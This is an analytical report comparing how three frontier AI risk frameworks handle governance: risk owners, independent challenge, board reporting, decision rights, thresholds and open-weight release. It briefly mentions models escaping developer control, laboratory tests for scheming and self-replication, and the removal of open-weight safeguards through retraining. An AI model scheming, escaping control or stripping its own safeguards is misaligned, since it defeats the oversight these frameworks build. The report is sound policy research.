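# Risk governance in the frontier AI risk management frameworks of SaferAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory with Concordia AI, and the Frontier Model Forum

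## The three frameworks, the two general standards and the terms they share

A frontier AI developer is a company or laboratory that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing software, answering chemistry questions and summarising contracts. The category has no exact boundary. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines frontier AI only as advances and models that push the limits of current capability, so the boundary moves with each release. A rough guide is whether a company has a safety policy, which is a published statement of how a developer identifies, limits and makes decisions about severe risks from its models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, lists twelve companies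 with such policies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. The guide is rough because a company can work at the frontier without publishing a policy.

The severe risks are mostly of three kinds: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and AI systems that act autonomously in harmful ways. In older industries, a public authority decides how much severe risk is acceptable. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for instance, allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and aircraft makers cannot relax that limit. Campos and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that AI had no equivalent, and that developers set their own level of acceptable risk implicitly, through the safeguards they chose to build.

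That leaves the decision with people inside the company, who work under pressure. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, cite estimates that major model releases come about every 110 days and that the computing power used for training grows four- to fivefold a year. Campos and colleagues add that managers at every level have reasons to pass good news upwards, so those at the top may receive only a small fraction of what they need to know. The danger also begins before release, since a thief can steal an unreleased model, staff can misuse it, and a model could escape its developers' control during training.

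According to Gomez and colleagues, outside testers examine particular capabilities and safeguards, but there is little evidence that anyone outside checks how the company as a whole makes decisions. Risk governance should fill that gap. It is the set of rules that determine who makes risk decisions, who checks them and who is accountable for them.

### Three bodies and who stands behind them

In this report, a "framework" is guidance on managing frontier AI risk from one of three bodies outside government. A company's own document is called a "safety policy", even if the company calls it a framework, as OpenAI does with its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework.

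SaferAI, a non-profit, set out its framework in a 2025 paper by Campos and colleagues. Fabien Roger, one of the six authors, was at Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, while he worked on it. The acknowledgements name ten people and no funder. Campos and colleagues borrow heavily from aviation, nuclear power and finance, and say they think AI companies have neglected the knowledge in those industries.

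The second framework was written by two organizations of quite different standing, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. The laboratory is a research institution backed by the Chinese state. Concordia AI calls it "state-backed" in *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank not involved in the framework, calls it "government-backed" in *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*. The laboratory also trains its own models, so it wrote the framework partly for itself. It is a founding member of the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as China's counterpart to other governments' AI safety institutes.

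Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse, describes it as a "Beijing-based social enterprise" working on AI safety and governance. In *Chinese AI*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Tse also called it independent and said its work includes sitting on national standards committees, advising government bodies and helping AI companies write safety frameworks. The term "social enterprise" does not specify how it is funded. Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory released version 1.0 of their framework in July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) on the conference presents it as China's first comprehensive framework for severe risks from general-purpose models, though Concordia AI is judging its own work here.

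The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association funded by its member companies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023. Its guidance is a series of technical reports on how developers put their safety policies into practice, and the Forum counts risk governance among the core elements of such a policy. When it introduced the series, it listed the same twelve published policies as METR. None came from a Chinese company, which is one reason to consider the Shanghai framework alongside the other two.

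SaferAI is a civil society organisation, meaning that it belongs neither to the state nor to business. People sometimes apply the term to all three groups. Concordia AI has some official claim to it, having attended the 2024 AI Seoul Summit as one of ten academic and civil society organisations, but its co-author, Shanghai AI Laboratory, is state-backed and builds models. The Frontier Model Forum is a business body, so the term does not usefully describe it.

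If the Forum's guidance lacks a requirement, one possible explanation is that the companies funding the guidance would not accept that requirement. That explanation does not apply to gaps in SaferAI's framework. But the Forum's members know firsthand how models are released, and they are more likely to follow rules they helped write.

The three frameworks are also connected to one another. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) has authors from both SaferAI and Concordia AI, including Malcolm Murray, who co-wrote SaferAI's framework. Campos and colleagues suggest that developers report incidents to industry bodies such as the Forum. So when two frameworks agree on a point, the agreement may reflect shared thinking rather than independent conclusions.

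### The three lines model

Much of the vocabulary of risk governance comes from the three lines model, a division of roles that banks and other large firms have used for years. The first line takes and manages risks. The second line advises and challenges the first. The third line, internal audit, tests the organisation's controls and reports to the board rather than to the managers it examines.

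Suppose a property company asks a bank for a £40 million loan. The lending manager who wants to approve it is in the first line, because her department earns money by lending and she has to explain the loss if the borrower defaults. The credit risk department, which has no lending targets, is in the second line. It reviews the same application and points out that the loan would take the bank past its own limit for commercial property. The bank's rules determine whether this objection blocks the loan or only sends the question up to a committee.

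Internal audit has no opinion on this loan. A year later, its staff check fifty loan files and find that in nine of them the credit risk department's objection arrived after the bank had paid out the money. They report this directly to the board's audit committee, without going through anyone in lending.

The second line checks the lending manager's decisions, because the manager may misjudge a borrower or want the deal too much. The third line is needed because the second can become less rigorous, as credit officers work beside lenders for years and eventually stop raising objections that nobody heeds.

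At an AI developer, the first line would include the executive who wants to release a new model. The second would be a risk team that reads the test results and can say if the results don't support release. Internal audit would check whether the tests came before the decision and whether anyone recorded when an executive overruled the risk team. Gomez and colleagues list release gates, escalation and override controls among the things an internal auditor could examine there.

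Gomez and colleagues cite Schuett (2024), who pointed to three problems with transferring the model from banking. These are friction with fast release cycles, a shortage of auditors with the technical knowledge, and the difficulty of staying independent in a company that its founders still run. Campos and colleagues describe all three roles for AI developers but do not use the model's name.

### Four elements of risk governance

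A **risk owner** is the named person responsible for managing a particular risk, rather than a committee or "the safety team". If everyone at a launch meeting shares responsibility for the risk that a model helps someone make a pathogen, no single person has to explain why a test was not run. The risk owner does not necessarily make the final decision, and may have to manage the risk from a model whose release someone else approved.

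**Independent challenge** is the questioning of risk decisions by people who neither make those decisions nor report to those who do. Many companies have a chief risk officer who reports to the chief executive. If the chief executive also decides on release, that officer does not meet the definition without a separate route to the board. An adviser whose pay and promotion depend on the decision-maker can still give good advice, but the arrangement does not protect that advice from the decision-maker's influence.

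**Board reporting** covers what the board of directors learns about risk, how often, and from whom. A board that hears only from senior managers gets the account of the people whose decisions it is supposed to oversee, so internal audit also reports to it directly. Many frontier developers have signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. According to Gomez and colleagues, it commits them to assess their own risk management processes and report the results to the board or an equivalent body. The code doesn't specify who does the assessment. Campos and colleagues give Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governing body separate from the company's board, as an example of an equivalent body.

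**Decision rights** are the stated authority to approve, stop or reverse training or release, and to accept residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. A decision rule states what should happen. For example, Campos and colleagues have a rule that a developer must put development on hold when it cannot bring its safeguards up to the required level. Decision rights determine who declares that the safeguards fall short, whether that person can act alone, and who may order work to resume. Similarly, a company can publish a precise risk tolerance, the level of risk it commits not to exceed, without making clear whose job it is to enforce it.

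### The two general standards and the test

The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023. It is a management system standard, so it sets requirements for an organisation's policies, roles and reviews, not for its products. Any organisation that provides or uses AI can adopt it and have an outside body audit and certify its compliance.

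The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, also published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023, for voluntary use by organisations of any kind. The framework divides risk management into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. NIST issues no certificate for following it.

Neither document is specific to frontier AI, so together they make a reasonable baseline for the three frameworks. A framework that contains nothing on governance beyond what these two documents cover adds little.

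Each requirement in a framework must be compared with the text of each standard. The standard may require the same thing, only suggest or allow it, or not address it. A hypothetical example is a requirement that someone outside the product team approve every release.

| Result | What the standard might contain | Does the framework go beyond it? |
|---|---|---|
| Requires | A person outside the product team approves each release | No |
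| Suggests or allows | Organisations should consider separate approval; or, more generally, they assign responsibility for release to someone | Yes, by making an option into a duty |
| Silent | Nothing about who approves releases | Yes, by adding something new |

The middle row takes the most judgement. Standards for every kind of organisation tend to use general wording, and a company can satisfy "assign responsibility for release" by giving the job to the head of product. Such a clause allows separate approval without requiring it. Standards rarely forbid extra care, so a standard counts as allowing a practice only if one of its clauses deals with the subject. Otherwise it counts as silent.

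A second difficulty is that the documents word their requirements differently. ISO standards use "shall" for a requirement, "should" for a recommendation and "may" for permission. Campos and colleagues mostly write "should", even for parts of their framework that they call essential, and everything in NIST's document is voluntary. The verb alone therefore doesn't show whether a document requires something. A better test is whether an organisation could honestly claim to follow the document without doing it.

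A framework can demand much more than ISO/IEC 42001 and still be harder to verify. It might, for example, call for a culture in which staff feel safe to raise concerns, which is a larger demand than keeping minutes of an annual management review. An outsider can check the minutes in an afternoon, but assessing the culture would take interviews, and even then two assessors might disagree. A company's claim to follow such a framework can therefore give an outsider less assurance than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

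Gomez and colleagues note that developers already hold security certifications, including ISO ones, and these give little information about who decides on a release. They are fairly optimistic about checking governance itself. Of three kinds of internal audit, they rate audits of decision rights, oversight and escalation as the cheapest, the least disruptive to releases and the slowest to go out of date. They rate audits of a model's behaviour worst on all three counts, partly because new ways of getting round safeguards keep appearing. These ratings are judgements, not measurements, but they give some reason to expect that an auditor could check a governance requirement, provided the framework words it precisely enough that following it leaves a record.

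## The SaferAI framework

The first version of SaferAI's framework left governance out. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, a post introducing the framework and the company ratings based on it, lists three dimensions: risk identification, risk tolerance and analysis, and risk mitigation. SaferAI omitted internal governance because it affects how well a company does on all three, so rating it separately might count the same strength twice. SaferAI said it would address governance in the next version.

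The February 2025 paper by Campos and colleagues added risk governance as a fourth component, alongside risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, and risk treatment. They sum up risk governance as "who does what" and "who verifies how it is done". Raz and Hillson's 2005 review of risk management standards treated governance as part of planning. Campos and colleagues followed NIST and made it a separate component because AI has little regulation and AI risk management is still new.

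### Risk tolerance and the rule for stopping

A developer that follows the framework starts by choosing a risk tolerance. Campos and colleagues eventually want this to be a number, the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity over a period of time. Until estimates improve, they accept a scenario with a probability, such as no more than a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. (The 10% presumably just illustrates the format, since it would be a very loose limit.) They think regulators should set the tolerance through a democratic process. Without such a regulator, they say, a developer should write down its own tolerance, consult the public, and justify any large departure from what other industries accept.

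The earlier SaferAI post explains why a company has to set its risk tolerance before any threshold. It describes a hypothetical argument between two people about whether the safeguards for one of Anthropic's AI safety levels are good enough. One describes a scenario that could kill more than a million people. The other estimates its probability at about 5% and, when pressed, accepts that risk because inaction seems at least as risky. Testing the model wouldn't settle this, because they disagree about how much risk to take. If a company publishes a capability threshold without a tolerance, whoever picked the threshold also decided how much risk the public would bear, and a director or auditor reading the policy can't see that decision.

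The developer then turns the tolerance into pairs of thresholds, one for a key risk indicator (KRI) and one for a key control indicator (KCI). A KRI is a measurable signal of risk, such as a model's score on a test of hacking skill. A KCI measures how well a safeguard works. If a model reaches the KRI threshold, the developer must reach the matching KCI threshold. If the developer cannot, it must put development on hold until sufficient controls are in place. Campos and colleagues write "must" here, a word they never apply to developers in their governance section.

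Their example, which they label as fictional, uses Cybench, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. If a model reaches 60% on it, the developer has to maintain security level 3 in order to keep the risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1% per year. The level comes from a scale, published by the research organisation RAND, for how hard a model is to steal. (The printed sentence refers to damages "below $500M", which must be a slip, since a limit on small losses would make no sense.)

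The paper doesn't show how the three numbers fit together, so the following toy calculation illustrates it with invented probabilities. Suppose the only scenario is that criminals steal the model and use it in an attack that causes $500 million in damage. The chance of theft is 10% a year at security level 2 and 2% at level 3. Criminals who steal the model have a 5% chance of carrying out such an attack if the model scores below 60%, and a 30% chance if it scores 60% or more.

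| Yearly risk of a $500 million attack | Security level 2 | Security level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Model scores below 60% | 10% × 5% = 0.5% | 2% × 5% = 0.1% |
| Model scores 60% or more | 10% × 30% = 3% | 2% × 30% = 0.6% |

Only the combination of a strong model and level 2 security exceeds 1%. A developer at level 2 is therefore limited to models that score at most 60%. If a new model scores 63%, the developer has to reach level 3 or stop.

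Campos and colleagues observe that any two of the tolerance, the KRI threshold and the KCI threshold determine the third. In the toy calculation, tightening the tolerance to 0.4% would rule out level 2 altogether and the stronger model at level 3. The developer would then need better security or a weaker model. They add that few safeguards exist for the most severe risks, so a developer can usually vary only capability.

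Real estimates would have to come from experts, for example through a Delphi survey, in which a panel revises its estimates over several rounds. Campos and colleagues suggest asking such a panel which cybersecurity task a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's odds of getting malware into an S&P 500 company by ten percentage points. They concede that such links are hard to establish, and that current methods cannot rigorously show that a KCI threshold keeps risk below the tolerance. The framework's firm stopping rule therefore depends on uncertain numbers that someone has to judge.

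The example also covers only theft. Criminals could misuse the same model through its ordinary interface, and the framework has deployment KCIs for that risk, such as how many times per month users bypass the model's safeguards.

Another type of KCI covers assurance processes, which are ways of showing that a model with dangerous abilities won't cause harm. According to Campos and colleagues, as of early 2025 nobody had demonstrated one that gives strong guarantees for large language models. Read strictly, the stopping rule would halt any developer whose model became dangerous enough to need such a process. But the paper's section on risk treatment calls for "credible plans" to develop these processes, and it's unclear whether a plan is enough to let development continue.

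Campos and colleagues want developers to settle most of this before the final training run, because strong security takes a long time to build and early work avoids the commercial pressure of a release date. Developers can use scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and the computing power used in training, to predict which thresholds it will cross. During training, they would measure the KRIs and do open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for dangers that nobody listed in advance.

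### Who decides and who challenges

The governance section has six categories: decision-making, advisory and challenge, culture, oversight, audit, and transparency.

The framework assigns decision-making to senior management. Senior managers called risk owners are responsible for specific risks, and a senior committee makes risk decisions. The framework also includes go/no-go protocols and an escalation process for quick decisions when the level of risk changes. The risk owners, committee and escalation process come from 2017 guidance on enterprise risk management by the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission. Enterprise risk management means managing all of a company's risks together, from lawsuits to supply failures. For the go/no-go protocols, Campos and colleagues cite management research on fast decisions and common errors of judgement.

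Malcolm Murray, who co-wrote the paper, explained the appeal of finance as a model for AI risk management in *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (AI Frontiers, 2025). In a financial institution, he wrote, one person tracks each type of risk, such as liquidity risk, and these owners meet regularly as a committee. The committee can act quickly because it has a single focus, and it can spot where owners should cooperate because it looks across all the risks. Murray thinks slow-changing industries such as nuclear power are poor models for AI. He contrasts them with banks, which can lose millions in seconds on the trading floor. Assigning an owner to each AI risk was not yet standard practice when he wrote.

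The executive summary of the framework describes the risk owner as "a person personally responsible for the management of a particular risk". The first version of the paper, dated 10 February 2025, and the third version both use this exact wording, and in both "personally" appears only in the summary. The governance section refers to senior managers "responsible for specific risks", and the passage on the risk register refers to an individual responsible for ensuring that the company manages the risk appropriately. The paper specifies no penalty for the risk owner, such as dismissal or legal liability, so "personally" seems to mean only that one named person is responsible.

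A senior executive, often called a chief risk officer, and a supporting central risk function handle advisory and challenge. The function runs the risk management process, questions whether management's decisions are sound, tracks risks, and prepares information for senior management and the board. Campos and colleagues describe this arrangement as common in many industries, where it is usually called enterprise risk management. They expect that without such people, deadlines and performance targets would outweigh safety.

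The chief risk officer is accountable for the process and must not own a risk, because that would create a conflict of interest. In the cyber example, if the officer also owned the cyber risk and had approved the security plan, she would have to report that her own plan was late when the new model scored 63% at security level 2. She would also be responsible for checking whether the test was reliable, even though she would benefit if it were not. If someone else owns the risk, she can question the plan and the test without having to defend either.

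This separates the jobs but does not specify whom the officer reports to. She could report to a chief executive who makes the release decisions, and the company would still be following the framework, but without fully independent challenge.

### The board and the auditors

Campos and colleagues describe the board of directors as the only body that oversees senior management's decisions and the one specifically responsible for considering the longer term. Without this oversight, managers may chase short-term performance and ignore risk. The board typically handles risk in a subcommittee, either an audit or a risk committee. US law has required listed companies to have audit committees since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, and financial firms often have a dedicated risk committee as well.

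Auditors test whether the risk management framework and the safeguards work. Campos and colleagues warn that without regular independent checks, risk management processes can deteriorate quickly and "become purely performative". Teams that work on a risk together may also be reluctant to criticise one another, and auditors are not subject to that peer pressure.

Internal audit can investigate any process in the company, and it reports to the board's audit committee. Campos and colleagues say this reporting line avoids conflicts of interest with the business. Internal auditors are employees, so if they reported to the managers they examine, those managers could cut their budget, influence their pay or quietly drop an awkward inquiry. A finding that the chief executive had released a model before the tests were complete would then go first to the chief executive. Reporting to the committee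 takes this control away from management and ensures that the directors hear the finding.

Internal auditors may lack expertise in technical risks, so most industries also use external auditors. Murray adds in AI Frontiers that two independent teams are more likely to catch a fault in time and often have complementary skills. Murray suggests that the outsiders who already test models for dangerous capabilities could go on to audit a developer's whole risk management.

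Most of the framework's sources on oversight and audit are rules for listed companies. For example, the New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have internal audit, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission requires an external auditor for financial statements. A privately held developer would be adopting these practices voluntarily. The abstract names aviation and nuclear power as models for the framework, but the governance section takes only one idea from aviation, a culture of speaking up, and none from nuclear power.

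These rules exist largely to protect investors, who lose money when a company manages its risks badly. If criminals used a stolen model to shut down a hospital network, most of the harm would fall on people with no stake in the developer. Murray argues in AI Frontiers that most risk management techniques were developed to protect a particular person or company, while some of the worst AI risks fall on society. He suggests drawing on environmental risk management to address this. Campos and colleagues want companies to disclose risks to society, but they don't ask the board to weigh those risks any differently from risks to the company, so a board could follow the framework and still treat a catastrophe mainly as a threat to the share price.

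### Culture and transparency

Culture has its own category because most people who create or notice risks work several levels below senior management. The paper takes its definition of risk culture, which some industries call safety culture, from the European Central Bank. It covers the norms and attitudes that shape how staff notice and control risks. The paper takes the idea of "just culture" from aviation, where staff can report problems without retaliation, including anonymously. Campos and colleagues think this is especially important at AI developers, where someone may discover a new danger by chance.

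SaferAI also stresses "tone at the top", the way leaders talk about risk and safety. If a chief executive treats a delayed launch as a failure, a written policy on speaking up is unlikely to help much, and leaders may underestimate risk because bad news never reaches them.

The culture category names no body or role. It doesn't specify who receives an anonymous report, who protects the person who made it, or whether the board learns of it. A developer could have the chief risk officer receive these reports, but then a complaint about the risk function would go to the person who runs it.

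For transparency, the framework calls for three kinds of disclosure, without which the public and regulators cannot judge whether a company manages risk adequately. First, listed companies in the US already describe the risks they face in their annual reports, and Campos and colleagues want AI developers to include the risks their products pose to society. Second, companies should publish details of their governance structure, as annual reports in the US and elsewhere already do. Third, they should report incidents to regulators or to an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum, because AI risks change quickly and errors can stay hidden. The paper sets no deadline for these reports and doesn't define how serious an incident must be to require one.

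### The risk register

The risk register is a central, continuously updated document that tracks every risk the company has identified and what the company is doing about each. All employees should be able to consult it. This is a bold proposal, because any engineer could then see that a model had passed a threshold and that the matching safeguard was not ready.

Campos and colleagues suggest six fields for each risk. The entry below fills them in for the model that scored 63%. The owner, dates and estimates are invented, and the risk figures continue the toy calculation. The figure for risk before any safeguards assumes a 50% chance each year that criminals steal an unprotected model.

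| Field | Entry for the risk of a cyberattack using a stolen model |
|---|---|
| Risk owner | Dana Okoye, vice-president for security |
| Risk level (riskiest model) | Inherent, before safeguards: 15% a year. Residual, at current security: 3% a year. Tolerance: below 1% a year |
| Key risk indicators | Cybench score: 63%, against a threshold of 60%. External signal: reported use of language models in cybercrime, rising |
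| Mitigation status and key control indicators | Required: security level 3. Achieved: level 2. External audit of level 3: not started |
| KRI/KCI mapping | Below 60%: level 2, expected residual risk 0.5%. At 60% or more: level 3, expected residual risk 0.6% |
| Action plan | Development on hold. Isolate the storage of the model's weights by 30 April; restrict which software can run on those machines by 15 May; expand the insider threat programme by 31 May; external audit in June. Okoye is responsible for all four, with twelve staff |

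An auditor could check every line of this by comparing the scores, dates and security level with the records they would leave elsewhere in the company.

The entry also reveals two weaknesses. First, the risk level applies to the riskiest model, while Campos and colleagues define the tolerance as an aggregate. Suppose the company has three such models at level 3, each with a residual risk of 0.6% a year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one $500 million attack in a year is about 1.8%, well over the limit, but the register still shows 0.6%. The paper compares the tolerance to a budget that developers divide among capabilities, which should prevent this, but none of the six fields records the total.

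Second, the register has no field for decisions. It would show that the residual risk is 3%, but not who accepted that level, when, or whether the chief risk officer objected. An internal auditor would want this information and would have to look for it in emails and meeting minutes. Campos and colleagues only suggest the six fields, so a company could add a seventh to record decisions.

### Decisions the framework leaves open

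The paper's glossary includes decision rights in its definition of risk governance, but the governance section assigns very few. Suppose the model in the example had scored 58%, just under the threshold. The chief risk officer wants to delay the release because she believes the testers didn't try hard enough to draw out the model's abilities. Okoye, who owns the risk, disagrees.

The framework has no rule for deciding who prevails. The officer can advise and challenge, but she has no veto, no power to pause the release and no stated right to take the dispute to the board. The escalation process is for changes in the level of risk, so a disagreement about whether the level has changed may not trigger it.

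Campos and colleagues want independent third parties to vet the testing protocols and to have the permission and resources to run their own evaluations. They also want testers to work as hard at drawing out a model's abilities as an attacker would. For security, they want outsiders to audit a containment KCI before anyone treats it as valid. This would help with the model that scored 63%, because a company following the framework could not declare on its own word that it had reached level 3. That comes close to giving the outside auditor a decision right.

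But these checks apply to measurements. If red teaming uncovers a serious new kind of attack that no threshold covers, the framework calls for additional risk analysis and updated thresholds, but it does not require developers to complete them before release.

The board's powers are also vague. The paper refers to "oversight" and "checks and balances", neither of which makes clear whether directors must approve a release or may reverse one. A board can normally dismiss a chief executive, so it could force a reversal. But few boards would do that over a single model, and a reversal may come too late if the developer has already published the weights.

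The framework also doesn't specify how often the board should hear about risk. The central risk function prepares "appropriate risk information" for the board, but isn't required to report before a release. This is a little surprising, because Campos and colleagues want testing protocols to specify how often developers evaluate a model, based on both computing power used and fixed periods of time. If major releases come about every 110 days, a board that reviewed AI risk once a year could find that three had gone out since its last review.

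The framework also doesn't specify who inside the company sets the risk tolerance, who declares that development is on hold, or who ends the hold. These gaps matter because current methods cannot prove the thresholds adequate, as Campos and colleagues accept. People will therefore disagree about the thresholds, and the company needs to know who decides.

In the framework's defence, companies have different structures, and a general framework can't set rules to suit each one. It calls for "clear go/no-go decision protocols", in which a company could answer all of these questions. However, a company could also write a protocol that lets its chief executive alone decide on every release after hearing the chief risk officer's objections, and still truthfully claim to follow the framework.

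The rest of the governance section can be sorted with the same test of whether a company could honestly claim to follow the framework without a given element. Some of the text recommends practices, and some only describes what other industries do.

| Element | Wording in the paper | Could a company follow the framework without it? |
|---|---|---|
| A named owner for each risk | Listed among the framework's main governance elements | No |
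| A chief risk officer who owns no risks | "there should be" | No |
| A central risk function | "it is common in many industries" | Arguably yes |
| Board-level oversight | "necessary" | No |
| A board committee for audit or risk | The board "typically has" one | Arguably yes |
| Internal audit | "internal auditors and/or external auditors" | Yes, if it has external auditors |
| Incident reporting outside the company | "vital" | No |
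| A named person or body that approves releases | None | Yes |

The result for internal audit is awkward, because Campos and colleagues explain at some length why it should report to the board. A company that relied only on external auditors would not have to decide whom internal audit reports to, but it would lose the only group with a mandate to examine any process from the inside.

### Later work by SaferAI

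SaferAI has since concentrated on the other weakness acknowledged in the 2025 paper, the lack of good risk models. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) treat risk modelling as mapping how a hazard leads to harm and estimating the likelihood and severity of each path. They review techniques from established industries, such as fault trees, which work backwards from a failure to its possible causes, and show how to adapt them to AI. They found that existing efforts in AI were fragmented.

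Henry Papadatos, one of the framework's two lead authors, also describes nine probabilistic models of AI-enabled cyberattacks that SaferAI has built. He calls them a first attempt and compares AI risk management today with nuclear safety before 1975, which relied on qualitative methods. Models like these could eventually replace the invented probabilities in the Cybench example with estimates that outsiders can examine.

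None of this revises the governance section. That section and the register did not change between the first and third versions of the paper, and as of October 2026, Papadatos's list of posts contained no new edition of the framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) used the framework's four components to score companies' safety policies but did not amend it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, which SaferAI staff co-wrote in 2026, identifies unsolved problems and who is best placed to tackle them, but according to its summary it proposes no specific solutions. For now, a developer that adopts the SaferAI framework has to decide for itself whose decision stands when the chief risk officer says no.

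## The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI framework

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI have published two versions of their framework, 1.0 in July 2025 and 2.0 in July 2026. Version 1.0 is also called SafeWork-F1, after the laboratory's SafeWork safety research programme. Concordia AI presents it as a guideline for developers of general-purpose models, so following it is voluntary.

Later in 2026, Tse, Galeev and colleagues published a companion document, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify. They go through version 2.0 stage by stage and identify which measures stop working once a developer has released the weights. The contributors come from Concordia AI and Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models.

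### The six parts

Both versions divide risk management into six parts. A developer first identifies the ways its model could cause severe harm, then sets thresholds for the risk it will not accept. It analyses the model throughout development and after release to see whether the model has reached those thresholds. It evaluates the results by placing the model in a green, yellow or red zone, and takes the mitigation measures required for that zone. The sixth part is governance, which in the companion covers the structures, oversight and accountability that keep the other five working. SaferAI's four components cover largely the same activities.

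The laboratory's project page, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, sorts risks by their source. Misuse comes from malicious outsiders, and loss of control comes from a model's tendency to undermine human control. Accidents come from human error or a model's misjudgement, and systemic risks from a mismatch between the technology and existing institutions. The laboratory tests models in seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion, scheming, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, and fraud by AI agents working together. None of these tests covers accidents in critical infrastructure.

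### Red lines and yellow lines

The yellow and red lines are older than the framework. In 2024 Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, proposed a "45-degree law", under which safety should advance in proportion to capability, like the diagonal on a graph of one against the other. According to Concordia AI, he also suggested marking danger with a yellow line and a red line. That December, *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) described the yellow line as a complement to company policies such as Anthropic's responsible scaling policy. Models below the line would need only basic testing, while those above it would need stricter safety protocols and stronger evidence that they were safe. SaferAI published its framework two months later, so the lines did not come from SaferAI's framework.

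In the framework, a red line marks an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line is an early warning that a model is getting close to one. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) quotes one of version 1.0's red lines for biology: "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". The evaluations for this red line include WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge, and LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks.

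The red line describes a change in the world, while the benchmarks measure what a model knows or can do. A model could answer nearly every question on WMDP-Bio and still be of little help to someone with no laboratory experience, because growing and handling a pathogen takes practical skill. Somebody has to decide which score means that the barrier has fallen, and competent biologists might well disagree.

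### What each zone permits

The zone determines which safeguards and governance procedures apply. Tse and colleagues describe the three zones in general terms and then adapt them for open-weight models.

| Zone | General rule | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Deploy with standard measures | Release the weights in full, if the risk stays broadly acceptable even after others modify the model |
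| Yellow | Deploy only with enhanced safeguards and authorisation | Release in stages, give access to vetted researchers, or offer the model through an interface while weighing release |
| Red | Take extraordinary measures, such as restricting development and deployment | Suspend or postpone release until re-evaluation |

Zhang and colleagues give a similar account of version 1.0. A developer whose model approaches a yellow line adds protection and oversight before going further, and crossing a red line "can trigger" limits on development or public release. The open-weight column is narrower than the general rule because its red zone suspends release but does not mention development. Under that column, a company could keep training a red-zone model, even though the model can pose dangers before release.

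Releasing a model's weights affects the yellow zone most. In version 2.0, as Tse and colleagues describe it, the safeguards for this zone include identity checks on users, limits on the inputs and outputs of the developer's interface, and oversight of where and how people deploy the model. All of these require the developer to control that interface.

Suppose a model is good at finding mistakes in virology protocols. A developer that hosts the model can have it refuse to do this for unverified users and close the accounts of people who keep trying. If the developer publishes the weights, an attacker can run the model privately and retrain it until it no longer refuses. Research cited in the companion found that a few steps of further training can often remove current safeguards, and that an attacker can prompt the model to write the harmful training examples. Tse and colleagues therefore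 want developers to treat an open-weight model as having crossed a threshold at a lower level of capability than a hosted one.

How much lower is a matter of judgement, which the companion bases on four dimensions: the deployment environment, the possible sources of threat, the model's enabling capability, and society's resilience, or ability to withstand and recover from harm. A model crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed what society can absorb. Tse and colleagues recommend a "holistic judgment" rather than a separate test for each dimension, and give no formula or weights.

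Resilience is the hardest of the four to apply. A country that screens orders for synthetic DNA can tolerate a more capable model than one that does not, so by the companion's reasoning the same model could exceed the threshold in one country but not in another. But published weights reach every country at once. Tse and colleagues refer to "the receiving society" without saying which society counts, so a developer could reach opposite conclusions about the same release depending on whether it chose its home market or the least prepared country.

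The companion says that small increases in risk can add up even when each release looks acceptable on its own, so developers should periodically review whether the trend has shifted the threshold. It doesn't set an interval for the review or assign it to anyone.

### Who decides, and what is known of the governance part

Tse and colleagues summarize the internal governance section of version 2.0 as "risk committees, review boards, and internal accountability lines". The governance text of versions 1.0 and 2.0 could not be opened, so this account relies on that summary and can't establish whether the framework names risk owners, provides for internal audit or reports to a board of directors, or uses the three lines model.

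A review board, one of the terms in the summary, is usually a committee that examines proposals, such as a university's ethics board. It need not be connected to a board of directors, and its members may all report to the people whose proposals they examine. "Accountability lines" probably means who answers to whom, which every organisation chart shows, so the phrase is not evidence that the framework separates risk-taking, challenge and audit.

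The companion's full text better shows how Concordia AI now approaches risk governance. It leaves developers to decide which zone a model belongs in, but doesn't name a person or committee to make that decision. Its general rule requires authorisation for the yellow zone but doesn't identify who grants it. Tse and colleagues expect developers to choose different ways of releasing a model depending on their risk tolerance. A company could therefore follow the companion even if its head of product both classified each model and approved its release.

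They also expect developers to have internal governance as a "foundation", but much of the detail comes from other people's proposals. These include internal audits that watch for failures and unsafe behaviour, committees for open-source releases, security assessments before release, and emergency response plans. The companion describes these proposals but does not adopt them as requirements or specify whom auditors or committees should report to.

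The framework is more definite about outside review. Models that exceed the best closed models need the most intensive testing before release, a third-party audit and continuous monitoring afterwards. Models that match the best closed models need standardised evaluations and shared safety guidance, and models well below that level need only simplified evaluation and self-governance by the community and industry.

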